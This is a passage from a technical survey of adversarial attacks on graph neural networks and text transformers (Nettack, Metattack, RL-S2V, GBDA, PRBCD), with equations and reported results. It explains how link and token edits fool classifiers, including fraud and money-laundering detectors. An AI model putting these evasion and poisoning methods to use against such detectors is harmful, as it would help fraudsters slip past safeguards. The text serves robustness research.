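The product $XW$ gives each node one score per class from its own features, and multiplying by $\hat{A}^2$ averages these scores over neighbours twice. For a target $v_0$ with old class $c_{\text{old}}$, the attack maximises the margin

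$$\max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} F_{v_0 c} - F_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}$$

The surrogate misclassifies the target when this margin is positive. The scores can replace log-probabilities because the softmax normalization shifts every class's score by the same amount, which cancels in the difference.

The search is greedy:

1. List every link flip and feature flip that the rules allow.
2. Compute the margin that each flip would produce.
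3. Make the best flip, whether it is a link or a feature.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Recomputing $\hat{A}^2$ for every possible link would take too long. But each of its entries is a sum over two-step routes:

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}} \sum_k \frac{\tilde{a}_{uk}\,\tilde{a}_{kv}}{\tilde{d}_k}$$

Here $\tilde{a}_{uk}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $k$ are linked or are the same node, and $\tilde{d}_k$ is the number of links $k$ has, including its self-link. Flipping the link between $m$ and $n$ changes only those two nodes' link counts and the routes that pass through them. Nettack can therefore update each entry in constant time, and it needs only the target's row, which is zero for every node more than two links away.

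Features are even easier because the scores are linear in $X$. Against the currently strongest wrong class $c$, adding feature $i$ to node $u$ changes the margin by exactly

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0 u}\,\left(W_{ic} - W_{i c_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

This is the weight of node $u$ in the target's average, multiplied by how much the feature favours the wrong class. Removing the feature has the opposite effect.

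Gradients are much less reliable for links. Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient with the actual change in the margin and found that it often gave a bad estimate, sometimes with the wrong sign. Nettack avoids this error on the surrogate by calculating the result of each flip. However, it learns $W$ once from the original graph and does not account for how retraining will change it.

### Tests meant to keep the edits unnoticed

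Nettack rejects edits that would noticeably change the graph's overall pattern of links. In many real networks, the number of nodes with $x$ links falls roughly as a power law, $x^{-\alpha}$. Nettack fits one such law to the original link counts, one to the altered counts and one to both together. It then computes

$$\Lambda = 2\left(l_{\text{original}} + l_{\text{altered}} - l_{\text{combined}}\right)$$

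where each $l$ is the log-likelihood of the counts under the fitted law. A large $\Lambda$ means that two separate laws describe the data much better than one. Nettack allows an edit only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004, a limit that two independent samples from the same power law would exceed 95% of the time.

The test is less strict than that figure suggests, because the altered graph shares almost all its links with the original. It also measures only the graph as a whole. A change that increases one paper's links from two to six may pass, although someone who inspects that paper could easily notice it.

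A second test covers features, such as the words of a paper. Removing a word is always allowed. Nettack may add word $i$ to node $u$ only if it has appeared often enough alongside the words $S_u$ already there:

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together in any paper, and $d_j$ is the number of different words that have appeared with $j$. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the highest value any word could reach. Suppose a paper contains only "bayesian", which has appeared with two other words, and "inference", which has appeared with four. A word that has appeared with both would score (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375, so the threshold is 0.1875. A word that has appeared only with "bayesian" scores 0.25 and passes, while one that has appeared only with "inference" scores 0.125 and fails. Because of the division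 by $d_j$, appearing with a very common word adds little to the score.

Without the word test, Nettack inserted "david" into papers on neural networks and "chemical" into papers on probabilistic models, although neither word occurred in any paper of the class it was added to. With the test, Nettack added words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" to the neural network papers, where they already occurred 25 and 28 times.

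### What Nettack achieved

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation graphs, Cora-ML (2,810 papers and 7,981 links) and Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,757 links), and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. For each of five random splits of the data, they chose 40 nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest confidence, the ten with the lowest confidence and 20 at random.

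They then retrained three kinds of model on each altered graph: a GCN, another graph neural network called Column Network, and DeepWalk, which learns an embedding for each node from the links alone. The table gives the share of targets that each retrained model classified correctly. The gradient and random attacks edit the target directly, and the random attack adds links only to nodes of other classes.

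| Data and model | No attack | Nettack, direct | Gradient attack | Random links | Nettack, influencers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 90% | 1% | 3% | 61% | 67% |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 84% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 82% | 2% | 10% | 46% | 59% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 88% | 2% | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| Citeseer, Column Network | 76% | 20% | 23% | 52% | 54% |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 71% | 1% | 5% | 38% | 48% |
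| PolBlogs, GCN | 93% | 6% | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| PolBlogs, Column Network | 92% | 47% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 63% | 6% | 37% | 30% | 91% |

Direct attacks made the GCN misclassify nearly every target, and they transferred well to DeepWalk, which works differently from the surrogate. On the citation graphs the gradient attack was almost as effective, so exact scoring made a large difference only on PolBlogs. The large attack budget also helped, since even random links to nodes in other classes caused many errors.

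The influencer attack used five random neighbours of the target and was much weaker. On PolBlogs it raised DeepWalk's accuracy on the targets from 63% to 91%, so edits that harm the surrogate can improve another model's accuracy.

The budget of allowed changes grew with the target's number of links, so well-connected nodes were only slightly safer. Direct attacks left 0.3% of targets with one to five links correctly classified, compared with 5% of those with more than 100.

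Editing links moved the surrogate's margin more than editing features did. Editing both worked best and needed about three changes to cause an error. A direct attack still did substantial damage when Nettack had access to only the 10% of nodes nearest the target, while an influencer attack needed access to about 75% of the graph.

### Learning to attack from labels alone

Nettack needs labelled nodes to train its surrogate model. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) developed RL-S2V, an attack that queries the target model and needs only its predicted labels. RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

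The program changes a fixed number of links one by one, then submits the altered graph to the target model. It receives a reward of +1 if the predicted label is wrong and −1 if it is right, with no reward for the intermediate steps. It learns from many attempts a function $Q$ that estimates the final reward from each possible edit, and it makes the edit with the highest estimate.

Scoring every pair of nodes would be slow, so RL-S2V picks the two ends of a link separately:

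$$Q_1(s, u) = \max_v Q_2(s, u, v)$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the graph. The program first chooses the node $u$ with the highest $Q_1$, then the partner $v$ with the highest $Q_2$. On Cora, this requires computing about 5,400 scores per edit instead of 3.7 million. Both functions are graph neural networks, so after training on some graphs the program can attack others without any queries.

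Dai and colleagues first attacked a model that counts the separate pieces (one to three) in a random graph. Because an ordinary program can count the pieces exactly, they could rule out every edit that changed the right answer. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, RL-S2V reduced the accuracy of a model with three rounds of message passing from 98.2% to 41.9%. On new graphs, without querying the model, it reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 40.0%. A model with five rounds kept 91.3% accuracy under attack on these small graphs but only 64.7% on graphs of 90 to 100 nodes.

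They then attacked GCNs that classify individual nodes, where the attacker could delete only one link within two steps of the target. One of the datasets, Finance, contains a day of transactions from an online shopping business, with 2.4 million nodes for buyers, sellers and credit cards. The model has to separate normal transactions from abnormal ones.

| Data | No attack | Random deletion | RL-S2V | Best possible deletion |
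|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.2% | 70.7% |
| Pubmed | 79.9% | 79.0% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 85.2% |

Deleting one edge made the GCN misclassify about 12% of the Cora papers it had classified correctly. These papers presumably depended heavily on one neighbour, like the fraudster with a score of −0.5.

RL-S2V came close to the best possible result, but an attacker who can make queries could instead try each nearby link. Learning is more useful when queries are unavailable. When RL-S2V attacked a second set of Cora papers without queries, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%. Random deletion lowered it to 78.4%, and the best deletion lowered it to 70.8%.

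### Poisoning as a problem within a problem

When the owner retrains the model on an altered graph, false links also affect the learned parameters. Nettack's edits survive retraining, but Nettack does not plan for it. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, made retraining part of the calculation. Their attack, which later papers call Metattack, aims to cause as many errors as possible across the whole graph. It has two levels:

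$$\max_{\hat{A} \in \Phi(A)} L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*, \hat{A}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \hat{A})$$

The owner solves the inner problem by training a model on the altered links $\hat{A}$. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing $\hat{A}$ from the allowed set $\Phi(A)$ so that the trained model performs badly. Testing each possible edit directly would require a separate training run.

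Metattack instead computes a gradient through the training process. Training is a series of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

and every step depends on the links $A$. The total effect of changing $A$ is therefore

$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

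where $\theta_T$ contains the parameters after the last step. The first term is the effect on a model whose parameters stay fixed. The second is the effect of the parameters that training would produce, which Metattack finds by following the dependence back through every step.

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows the difference. Let $a$ be 1 if a certain link exists and 0 if not, and let the training loss be $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$. One training step from $\theta = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $\theta = 0.5a$. If the attacker's loss is $\theta$, the link does not appear in it, so the first term is 0 and the link seems harmless. The second term is 0.5, which is exactly how much adding the link raises the loss after training.

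Each round of Metattack has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the current graph from new random parameters, for 100 steps in the main experiments.
2. Compute the gradient of the attacker's loss for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse the sign for pairs that already share a link, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
4. Flip the allowed link with the highest value.

The attacker does not know the correct labels of the unlabelled nodes, so one version of Metattack uses the loss on the labelled nodes. The stronger version first trains a model to predict the missing labels, then tries to make the retrained model predict different ones. Neither version needs access to the owner's model, but both assume that the attacker has the same graph, features and training labels as the owner.

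### What a 5% budget did

Zügner and Günnemann let each attack change a number of links equal to 5% of those in the graph. The table shows the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the altered graph. DICE, a simple comparison method, randomly deletes links within classes and adds links between them. It uses all the correct labels, including those unavailable to the other attacks. Nettack, which attacked randomly chosen nodes one after another, did not finish within three days on two of the graphs.

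| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient without the training term | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Nettack on random targets | – | 31.9% | – |
| Metattack, loss on known labels | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Metattack, loss on predicted labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

The training term accounts for nearly all the damage, since attacks using the gradient without it had little effect. On Cora-ML, about 400 changed links caused about 200 extra errors. On Citeseer, the attack made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the links.

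On Cora-ML, changing 1% of links raised the GCN's error rate by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 7.9 points for 5% and 17.9 for 10%. The second 5% did more damage than the first, so the attack lacked the diminishing returns that would guarantee that greedy search is close to optimal. With a 10% budget, an attacker who saw only 30% of the nodes raised the error rate to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% for one who saw the whole graph.

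The attack transferred unevenly to other models. On PolBlogs it raised DeepWalk's error rate from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than guessing randomly between the two classes. On Citeseer it had no effect on DeepWalk.

Most of the edits fit the averaging example, as 71.4% added a link between nodes of different classes and another 15.3% deleted a link within a class. But the damage came mainly from the GCN learning the wrong parameters during training, rather than from bad averages at prediction time. In a further test on Cora-ML with 25% of links changed, a GCN trained on the original graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. A GCN trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate, even on the original graph.

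DICE makes only these two kinds of edit and did far less damage, so linking unlike nodes is not enough. Zügner and Günnemann looked for other features that distinguish Metattack's links, but found only a slight preference for nodes that are far apart and have few links. They did not establish why the edits work so well. In *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) discuss methods that remove links to improve a model. With the same GCN, graph and share of changed links, one such method left the model far more accurate than an attack did, so the number of changed links is a poor measure of harm.

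Metattack's main practical limit is memory, because it computes a gradient for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at about 20,000 nodes. For the Finance graph, one table of these gradients would take about 23 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Later attacks that treat links as probabilities can process a small random part of the table at a time.

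### Their role as tests in 2026

Nettack and Metattack remain reference points. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) uses them as its two examples of attacks, the first against a single node and the second against a whole model. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) credits them with establishing the standard threat model, in which an attacker uses the model's loss to help choose a limited number of links to change.

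However, surviving existing attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting*, tested fraud detectors against several established attacks, then added a greedy attack that tries every candidate link on the model at each step. The greedy attack lowered the worst-case AUC of ordinarily trained nonlinear detectors by a median of a further 0.108. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fraudulent node above a random honest one.

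Counting wrong labels can also miss harmful attacks. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes attacks that change a model's confidence but not its label. If an attacker lowers a fraudulent account's score from 99% to 60%, the label is still "fraudulent", but an automated system may no longer act on it.

### Which links a real attacker can change

Nettack can link an attacker node to any other node without the other side's approval. This is realistic where anyone can send a payment, follow an account or cite a paper, but less so for friendships, which the other person has to accept. Deleting links is often even harder, since an author cannot remove citations from other people's papers and a customer cannot erase a bank's record of past payments.

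Metattack assumes an attacker with much more access, who can change links between any two nodes in the graph. On Cora-ML, the attacker would need to alter about 400 links, most of them between papers by unrelated authors. In a social network, the attacker would have to control at least one account in each false friendship. Bahi notes that real attackers may be unable to change arbitrary links, and concludes that robustness matters more in some applications than in others. An attacker can avoid part of this problem by creating new accounts, which is a different kind of attack called node injection.

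Platforms can also restrict edits. Dai and colleagues suggest treating users as suspicious if they add or delete many friends in a short time, or befriend someone with whom they share no friends. The second rule would block the links to distant strangers that work so well in the averaging example.

Heijmans and colleagues tested a more realistic attacker on synthetic bank data from IBM. In their test, money launderers can redirect only their own illegal payments, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. The launderers cannot add payments or change the sender, amount or time. The detector treats repeated payments between two accounts as separate links, which an ordinary adjacency matrix of zeros and ones cannot represent.

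Even with these limits, the attack reduced PR-AUC by up to a fifth. PR-AUC measures how well a detector finds illegal payments without raising false alarms, averaged over all alert thresholds. The launderers had to redirect a large share of their payments to get this result. Redirecting 5% or less reduced PR-AUC by less than 5%, and redirecting payments at random lowered it much less than the attack did.

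The setup still favours the attacker by assuming that the launderers know the detector's parameters and can use every criminal account in the data, as if all of them belonged to one organisation.

In a separate experiment on artificial transaction patterns, Heijmans and colleagues updated the noticeability test. They penalised the attack for changing the number of two-way transfers and three-account loops, which are common in money laundering and which a bank might monitor. A small penalty greatly reduced these changes and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. Like Nettack's tests, the penalty covers only certain statistics, so a bank that monitors others might still notice the attack.

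A fixed budget also treats all links as equally easy to change. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim point out that reviewing a popular product creates a link almost for free, while reusing an old, established account is expensive. They set separate prices for adding and deleting each type of link, then compared detectors that use the graph with similar detectors that ignore it. In 58 of 90 combinations of data, model and prices, the detector that used the graph did better than its counterpart without an attack but worse under one.

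On a graph of Yelp reviews, a graph neural network had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.836 for a network that used only each review's own features. When changing links between reviews by the same user used little of the attack budget, a small budget reduced the graph neural network's AUC to 0.043 and left the other network's unchanged. When changing those links used more of the budget, even a budget ten times as large reduced the graph neural network's AUC only to 0.639.

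Prices can also make deletion the better choice. In one of their artificial graphs, fraudsters could make the graph useless to the detector most cheaply by deleting all their identity links to accomplices and adding very few links of other kinds. Fraudsters with no links were especially easy to disguise. In a graph of listed companies, 70% to 91% of fraudulent firms had no neighbours through a given type of link, so a single false link determined the entire neighbourhood average. All the prices in the study are assumed, and Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim say the next step is to measure real ones.

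## Turning yes-or-no edits into probabilities

HotFlip and Metattack compute a gradient at the current text or graph and then make a whole edit, although the gradient is reliable only for small changes. With relaxation, the attacker instead assigns each possible edit a probability between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts all the probabilities together before making any real edit. The attacker can therefore drop an edit that looked promising at first, which a greedy search rarely allows.

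The basic method has five steps:

1. Give every possible edit a probability, usually starting near 0.
2. Feed the model a blend of the original and edited inputs, weighted by these probabilities, and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move each probability in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the probabilities add up to more than the budget, lower them until they fit, then return to step 2.
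5. After enough rounds, draw several sets of real edits at random from the probabilities, test them on the model and keep the most damaging set.

### Links with fractional weights

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, applied this method to links. If $b$ is 1 for an existing link and 0 for a missing one, and $p$ is the probability of flipping it, the blended graph gives the link the weight

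$$w = b + (1 - 2b)\,p$$

With an edit probability of $p = 0.3$, a missing link gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing link's weight drops from 1 to 0.7. A GCN can still compute its weighted averages with these fractions.

To stay within the budget $\Delta$, the attack subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every probability, then sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. It chooses $\mu$ so that the total equals $\Delta$. Suppose the budget is two edits and a gradient step has produced the values 1.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.25 gives probabilities of 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2. A random draw then always includes the first edit and sometimes the second or third. About 23% of draws include all three, which exceeds the budget, so the attack discards them. Xu and colleagues made 20 draws and kept the best valid one.

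They tested the attack on a GCN with fixed parameters, changing 5% of the links. The table shows the share of 1,000 test papers that the GCN misclassified. The greedy attack is a version of Metattack without the training term.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Metattack | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy gradient attack | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Relaxed attack, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
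| Relaxed attack, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

Metattack is at a disadvantage here because it is designed for a model that the owner will retrain. Xu and colleagues also built a version of their attack for retrained models, which alternates between updating the edit probabilities and retraining the model. Its best error rates were 30.8% on Cora and 39.6% on Citeseer, compared with 29.6% and 39.7% for Metattack. Xu and colleagues warn that retraining may have produced poor parameters, which would add errors that neither attack caused.

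### The relaxation gap

The blended input can mislead the attacker. Suppose the loss depends on one possible edit as $4p(1-p)$. The loss is 0 whether the attacker leaves the input alone ($p = 0$) or makes the edit ($p = 1$), so the edit is useless. But the gradient at $p = 0$ is 4, and gradient steps lead to $p = 0.5$, where the loss appears to be 1. Sampling with that probability either makes the edit or leaves the input alone, so the actual loss is still 0.

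This difference between the loss on the blended input and the loss on real inputs is the relaxation gap. It arises because the attack computes the loss of an average input, while the attacker needs a high average loss over real inputs. In the example, that average is $(1-p) \times 0 + p \times 0 = 0$ for every $p$. Testing the final draws on the model keeps the attacker from mistaking a high loss on the blended input for a success, but it cannot find better edits that the search missed.

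Rounding to real edits after every gradient step can erase the attack's progress. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) points out that if a step raises a missing link from 0 to 0.2, rounding returns it to 0. Its attack stores an unrestricted number for each link, converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and rounds only at the end.

### Token probabilities

A link has two options, while a token position has as many options as the vocabulary has tokens. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, therefore used a matrix $\Theta$ with one row per position and one column per token. Their attack, GBDA, converts each row into probabilities $\pi_i$ with a softmax and gives the model a weighted average of embeddings:

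$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_{ij}\, e(j)$$

If "film" has a probability of 0.9 and "movie" 0.1, the model receives a weighted average of their embeddings, one tenth of the way from "film" to "movie". An attack that optimised these averages directly might find a mixture of many tokens that stops working once a single token replaces it. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* reports a similar problem, in which an optimised embedding stopped working when converted to real tokens.

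GBDA reduces this risk with Gumbel-softmax sampling, which produces random inputs that are close to real tokens but still have gradients. Adding a certain kind of random noise $g_{ij}$ (from the Gumbel distribution) to each entry of a row and taking the largest result is the same as drawing a token from the row's probabilities. The largest value jumps from one token to another, so it has no useful gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with

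$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\right)}$$

Suppose two tokens have entries of 2 and 1, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%. One draw adds noise of 0.2 and 1.5, which brings the totals to 2.2 and 2.5, so the second token is chosen. With a temperature $T$ of 1, the model receives a blend with 57% of the second token. With a temperature of 0.1, the blend has 95% of the second token and is close to a real choice. Lowering the temperature therefore narrows the relaxation gap, but the gradients deteriorate as the temperature approaches 0. A high temperature gives smooth gradients, but for inputs that are further from real ones. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a two-option version that samples links.

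The starting values also matter. GBDA sets the entry for each original token to 12 or 15 and all others to 0, which gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99% with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) started at 20 on FinBERT, a BERT model for financial text, to stay very close to the real input. At the resulting probability of 99.994%, the softmax barely responded to small changes in the entries. Gradient-based estimates failed for changes far smaller than any genuine paraphrase.

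### Penalties in place of a budget

GBDA has no fixed limit on the number of changed words. It minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\tilde{\pi})\right] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\left(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}(x, \tilde{\pi})\right)$$

The first term falls as the classifier gets closer to an error and reaches zero once it is wrong by a chosen margin. The second penalises poor fluency and is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The third penalises lost meaning, measured with BERTScore. This score matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text by comparing embeddings that take context into account, and it gives rare words more weight. The attack takes 100 gradient steps, estimating the gradient at each step from ten random samples. It then draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the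 first that the classifier gets wrong. This takes about 20 seconds per text, roughly as long as BERT-Attack.

In white-box tests on 1,000 texts per dataset, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG's News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. The accuracy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell to 6.6%, 2.9% and 7.6% on the same datasets.

The probabilities are also useful for transfer attacks, because the attacker can keep drawing new texts from them. Guo and colleagues optimised $\Theta$ on GPT-2, then submitted up to 1,000 draws per text to BERT, using only its predicted labels. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. The other three attacks query BERT directly and need its predicted probabilities.

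| Attack | AG's News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, transferred from GPT-2 | 8.8% (107) | 2.6% (43) | 8.5% (116) |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% (213) | 5.1% (273) | 11.4% (454) |
| TextFooler | 12.6% (357) | 6.6% (743) | 13.6% (1,134) |
| BAE | 13.0% (419) | 12.0% (434) | 24.0% (592) |

The query counts exclude the white-box work on GPT-2. Some of the TextFooler figures also match those that Jin and colleagues published for their own BERT, so the attacks may not all have been run on the same copy of the model. BAE lowered accuracy the least on Yelp and IMDB, but its texts stayed closest to the originals on all three datasets.

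The penalties improve the text but don't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Without the fluency penalty, GBDA produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission". With it, GBDA changed an article about Turkey's talks with the European Commission into one about Barcelona's talks with the "eurozone Union". In a test of reasoning about sentence pairs, GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value". This removed the contradiction between the sentences, so the model's new answer may have been correct.

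Converting tokens to text and back can also change them. GBDA might produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokeniser then splits the word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after the conversion.

GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also optimises about 1.5 million numbers for a 50-token text, although most successful attacks change only a few words. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) limits the search to vulnerable words. Its attack breaks these words into smaller pieces and uses Gumbel-softmax to find replacement pieces, penalising visible differences and changes in length. Yang and colleagues had already developed a learned attack, Gumbel Attack, in 2018, alongside their Greedy Attack.

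### Graphs too large for a full table

Like Metattack, a relaxed attack on links normally stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) calculated the memory needed to store a full table of links, at four bytes per entry, and a list of only the existing links.

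| Graph | Nodes | Full table | Existing links only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The attack also needs memory for gradients and intermediate results. On PubMed, it uses about 20 GB, roughly 13 times the size of the table.

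Geisler and colleagues avoid the full table with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD). The attack draws a random block of possible links and optimises only those. After each gradient step and budget correction, many links have a probability of 0, and PRBCD replaces them with new random ones. It always replaces at least half of the block, including the links with the lowest positive probabilities if too few are at 0. Later it stops replacing links, refines the probabilities of those that remain and samples real edits. Memory use depends on the size of the block instead of the number of possible links.

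The attack may never consider most of the possible links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) adapts relaxed attacks to particular defences, and applies PRBCD with blocks of 1 million links to the arXiv graph, which has about 14 billion possible links. Even if the attack had redrawn the whole block in each of its 200 search rounds, it would have examined at most 1.4% of them.

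PRBCD works anyway because many different links do similar damage. On Cora-ML, PRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5% by changing 10% of the links, while the attack that stored the full table lowered it to 66.2%. Block size matters more on larger graphs, although running the attack longer can partly make up for a small block.

### Spending the budget on the right nodes

An attack on a whole graph has to divide one budget among many nodes, and maximizing the usual cross-entropy loss divides it badly. This loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is now the probability that the model gives the correct class. If a misclassified node's $p$ falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss rises by 2.3, but the model makes no new error. Lowering another node's $p$ from 0.55 to 0.45 may cause a new error but raises the loss by only 0.2. Geisler and colleagues found that cross-entropy attacks with small budgets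 mostly targeted nodes that the model already got wrong. In some runs, the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its original level.

Ignoring misclassified nodes in a relaxed attack makes them move back and forth across the decision boundary. Once a node's label flips, its gradient becomes zero and no longer pushes up the probabilities of the links that flipped it. The budget correction still subtracts $\mu$ from those probabilities in every round, so they fall until the model classifies the node correctly again.

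Geisler and colleagues instead use the tanh margin loss,

$$\tanh\left(\max_{c \ne y} z_c - z_y\right)$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before the softmax and $y$ is the correct class. The slope of tanh is 1 when the two scores are equal, 0.42 when they differ by 1 and 0.01 when they differ by 3. Nodes near the boundary therefore get most of the budget. A node that has just flipped still gets some support, which fades as the model becomes more confident in the wrong class.

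The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after each attack changed 10% of the links. The relaxed attack here stores the full table.

| Loss | Greedy gradient attack | Relaxed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all nodes | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Cross-entropy, correctly classified nodes only | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Margin, zero after an error | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

On an ordinary GCN, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice between greedy and relaxed search. With ordinary cross-entropy, the relaxed attack did slightly more damage, as Xu and colleagues had found. But when each attack used its best loss, the greedy one did two percentage points more damage.

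On Products, a graph of items that shoppers buy together, changing about 2% of the links, or more than a million, lowered accuracy to below 60%. That is about the accuracy of a network that ignores links. Attacks on single nodes need far fewer changes. On Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues attacked a model designed for very large graphs, allowing at most one change for every four links the target node had. They succeeded about 90% of the time using less than 11 GB of memory. They estimated that earlier methods would have needed about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

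PRBCD also benefits from using the target model's own gradients. On arXiv with the same relative budget, it fooled a GCN for 92% of targets, compared with 58% for SGA, an attack that uses the same kind of linear surrogate as Nettack. None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the best edits, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the relaxation gap during an attack.

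### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node exchange information with every other node through attention, so weighting the links, as in a GCN, doesn't capture all of the graph's effect on a prediction. Many of these models represent the graph's structure with position encodings, which describe where each node is. Some encodings are defined only when each link is either present or absent. Graphormer, for example, learns one vector for nodes with three links and another for nodes with four, but has none for a node with 3.4.

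Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built relaxed versions of five such models. They required each version to give the same predictions as the original on real graphs, to change continuously between them, and to add little computation. The main changes were as follows:

- **Number of links.** A node with 3.4 links gets 60% of the encoding for three and 40% of the encoding for four.
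- **Shortest paths.** A link with weight $w$ has length $1/w$, so a weight of 0.5 counts as two steps. The model then interpolates between the values for whole distances.
- **Attention that depends on links.** The model multiplies each unnormalised attention weight by the probability that the link exists. A model called SAN treats linked and unlinked pairs separately, so the relaxed version includes every pair in both groups, with weights $w$ and $1 - w$.
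- **Spectral encodings.** These use eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links. Reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives an equally valid one, and a tiny edit can make the encoding jump when two eigenvalues are equal. The attack estimates the effect of an edit with a formula for small changes to a matrix.

Random-walk encodings, which GRIT uses, needed no special treatment because they are already continuous functions of the link weights.

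A drawback of the path rule is that a new link between two nodes four steps apart has no effect on any distance until its weight exceeds 1/4. Until then, any evidence of the link's value to the attack has to come through other parts of the model.

Foth and colleagues tested the attacks on fake-news detectors. Each graph shows how users retweeted a news story, and the attacker adds real users from other graphs as extra retweeters. In the blended graph, each added user has a probability of belonging to the graph. A user with two possible links to the graph, each with a probability of 0.5, belongs to it with probability $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

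The table shows accuracy with a budget of 10% of the links. Random search tried as many random edits as the relaxed attack used model evaluations. The figures come from 50 test graphs per dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Model | News | No attack | Random search | Relaxed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Political | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| Graphormer | Celebrity | 98% | 61.5% | 38% |
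| GRIT | Political | 98% | 76% | 34.5% |
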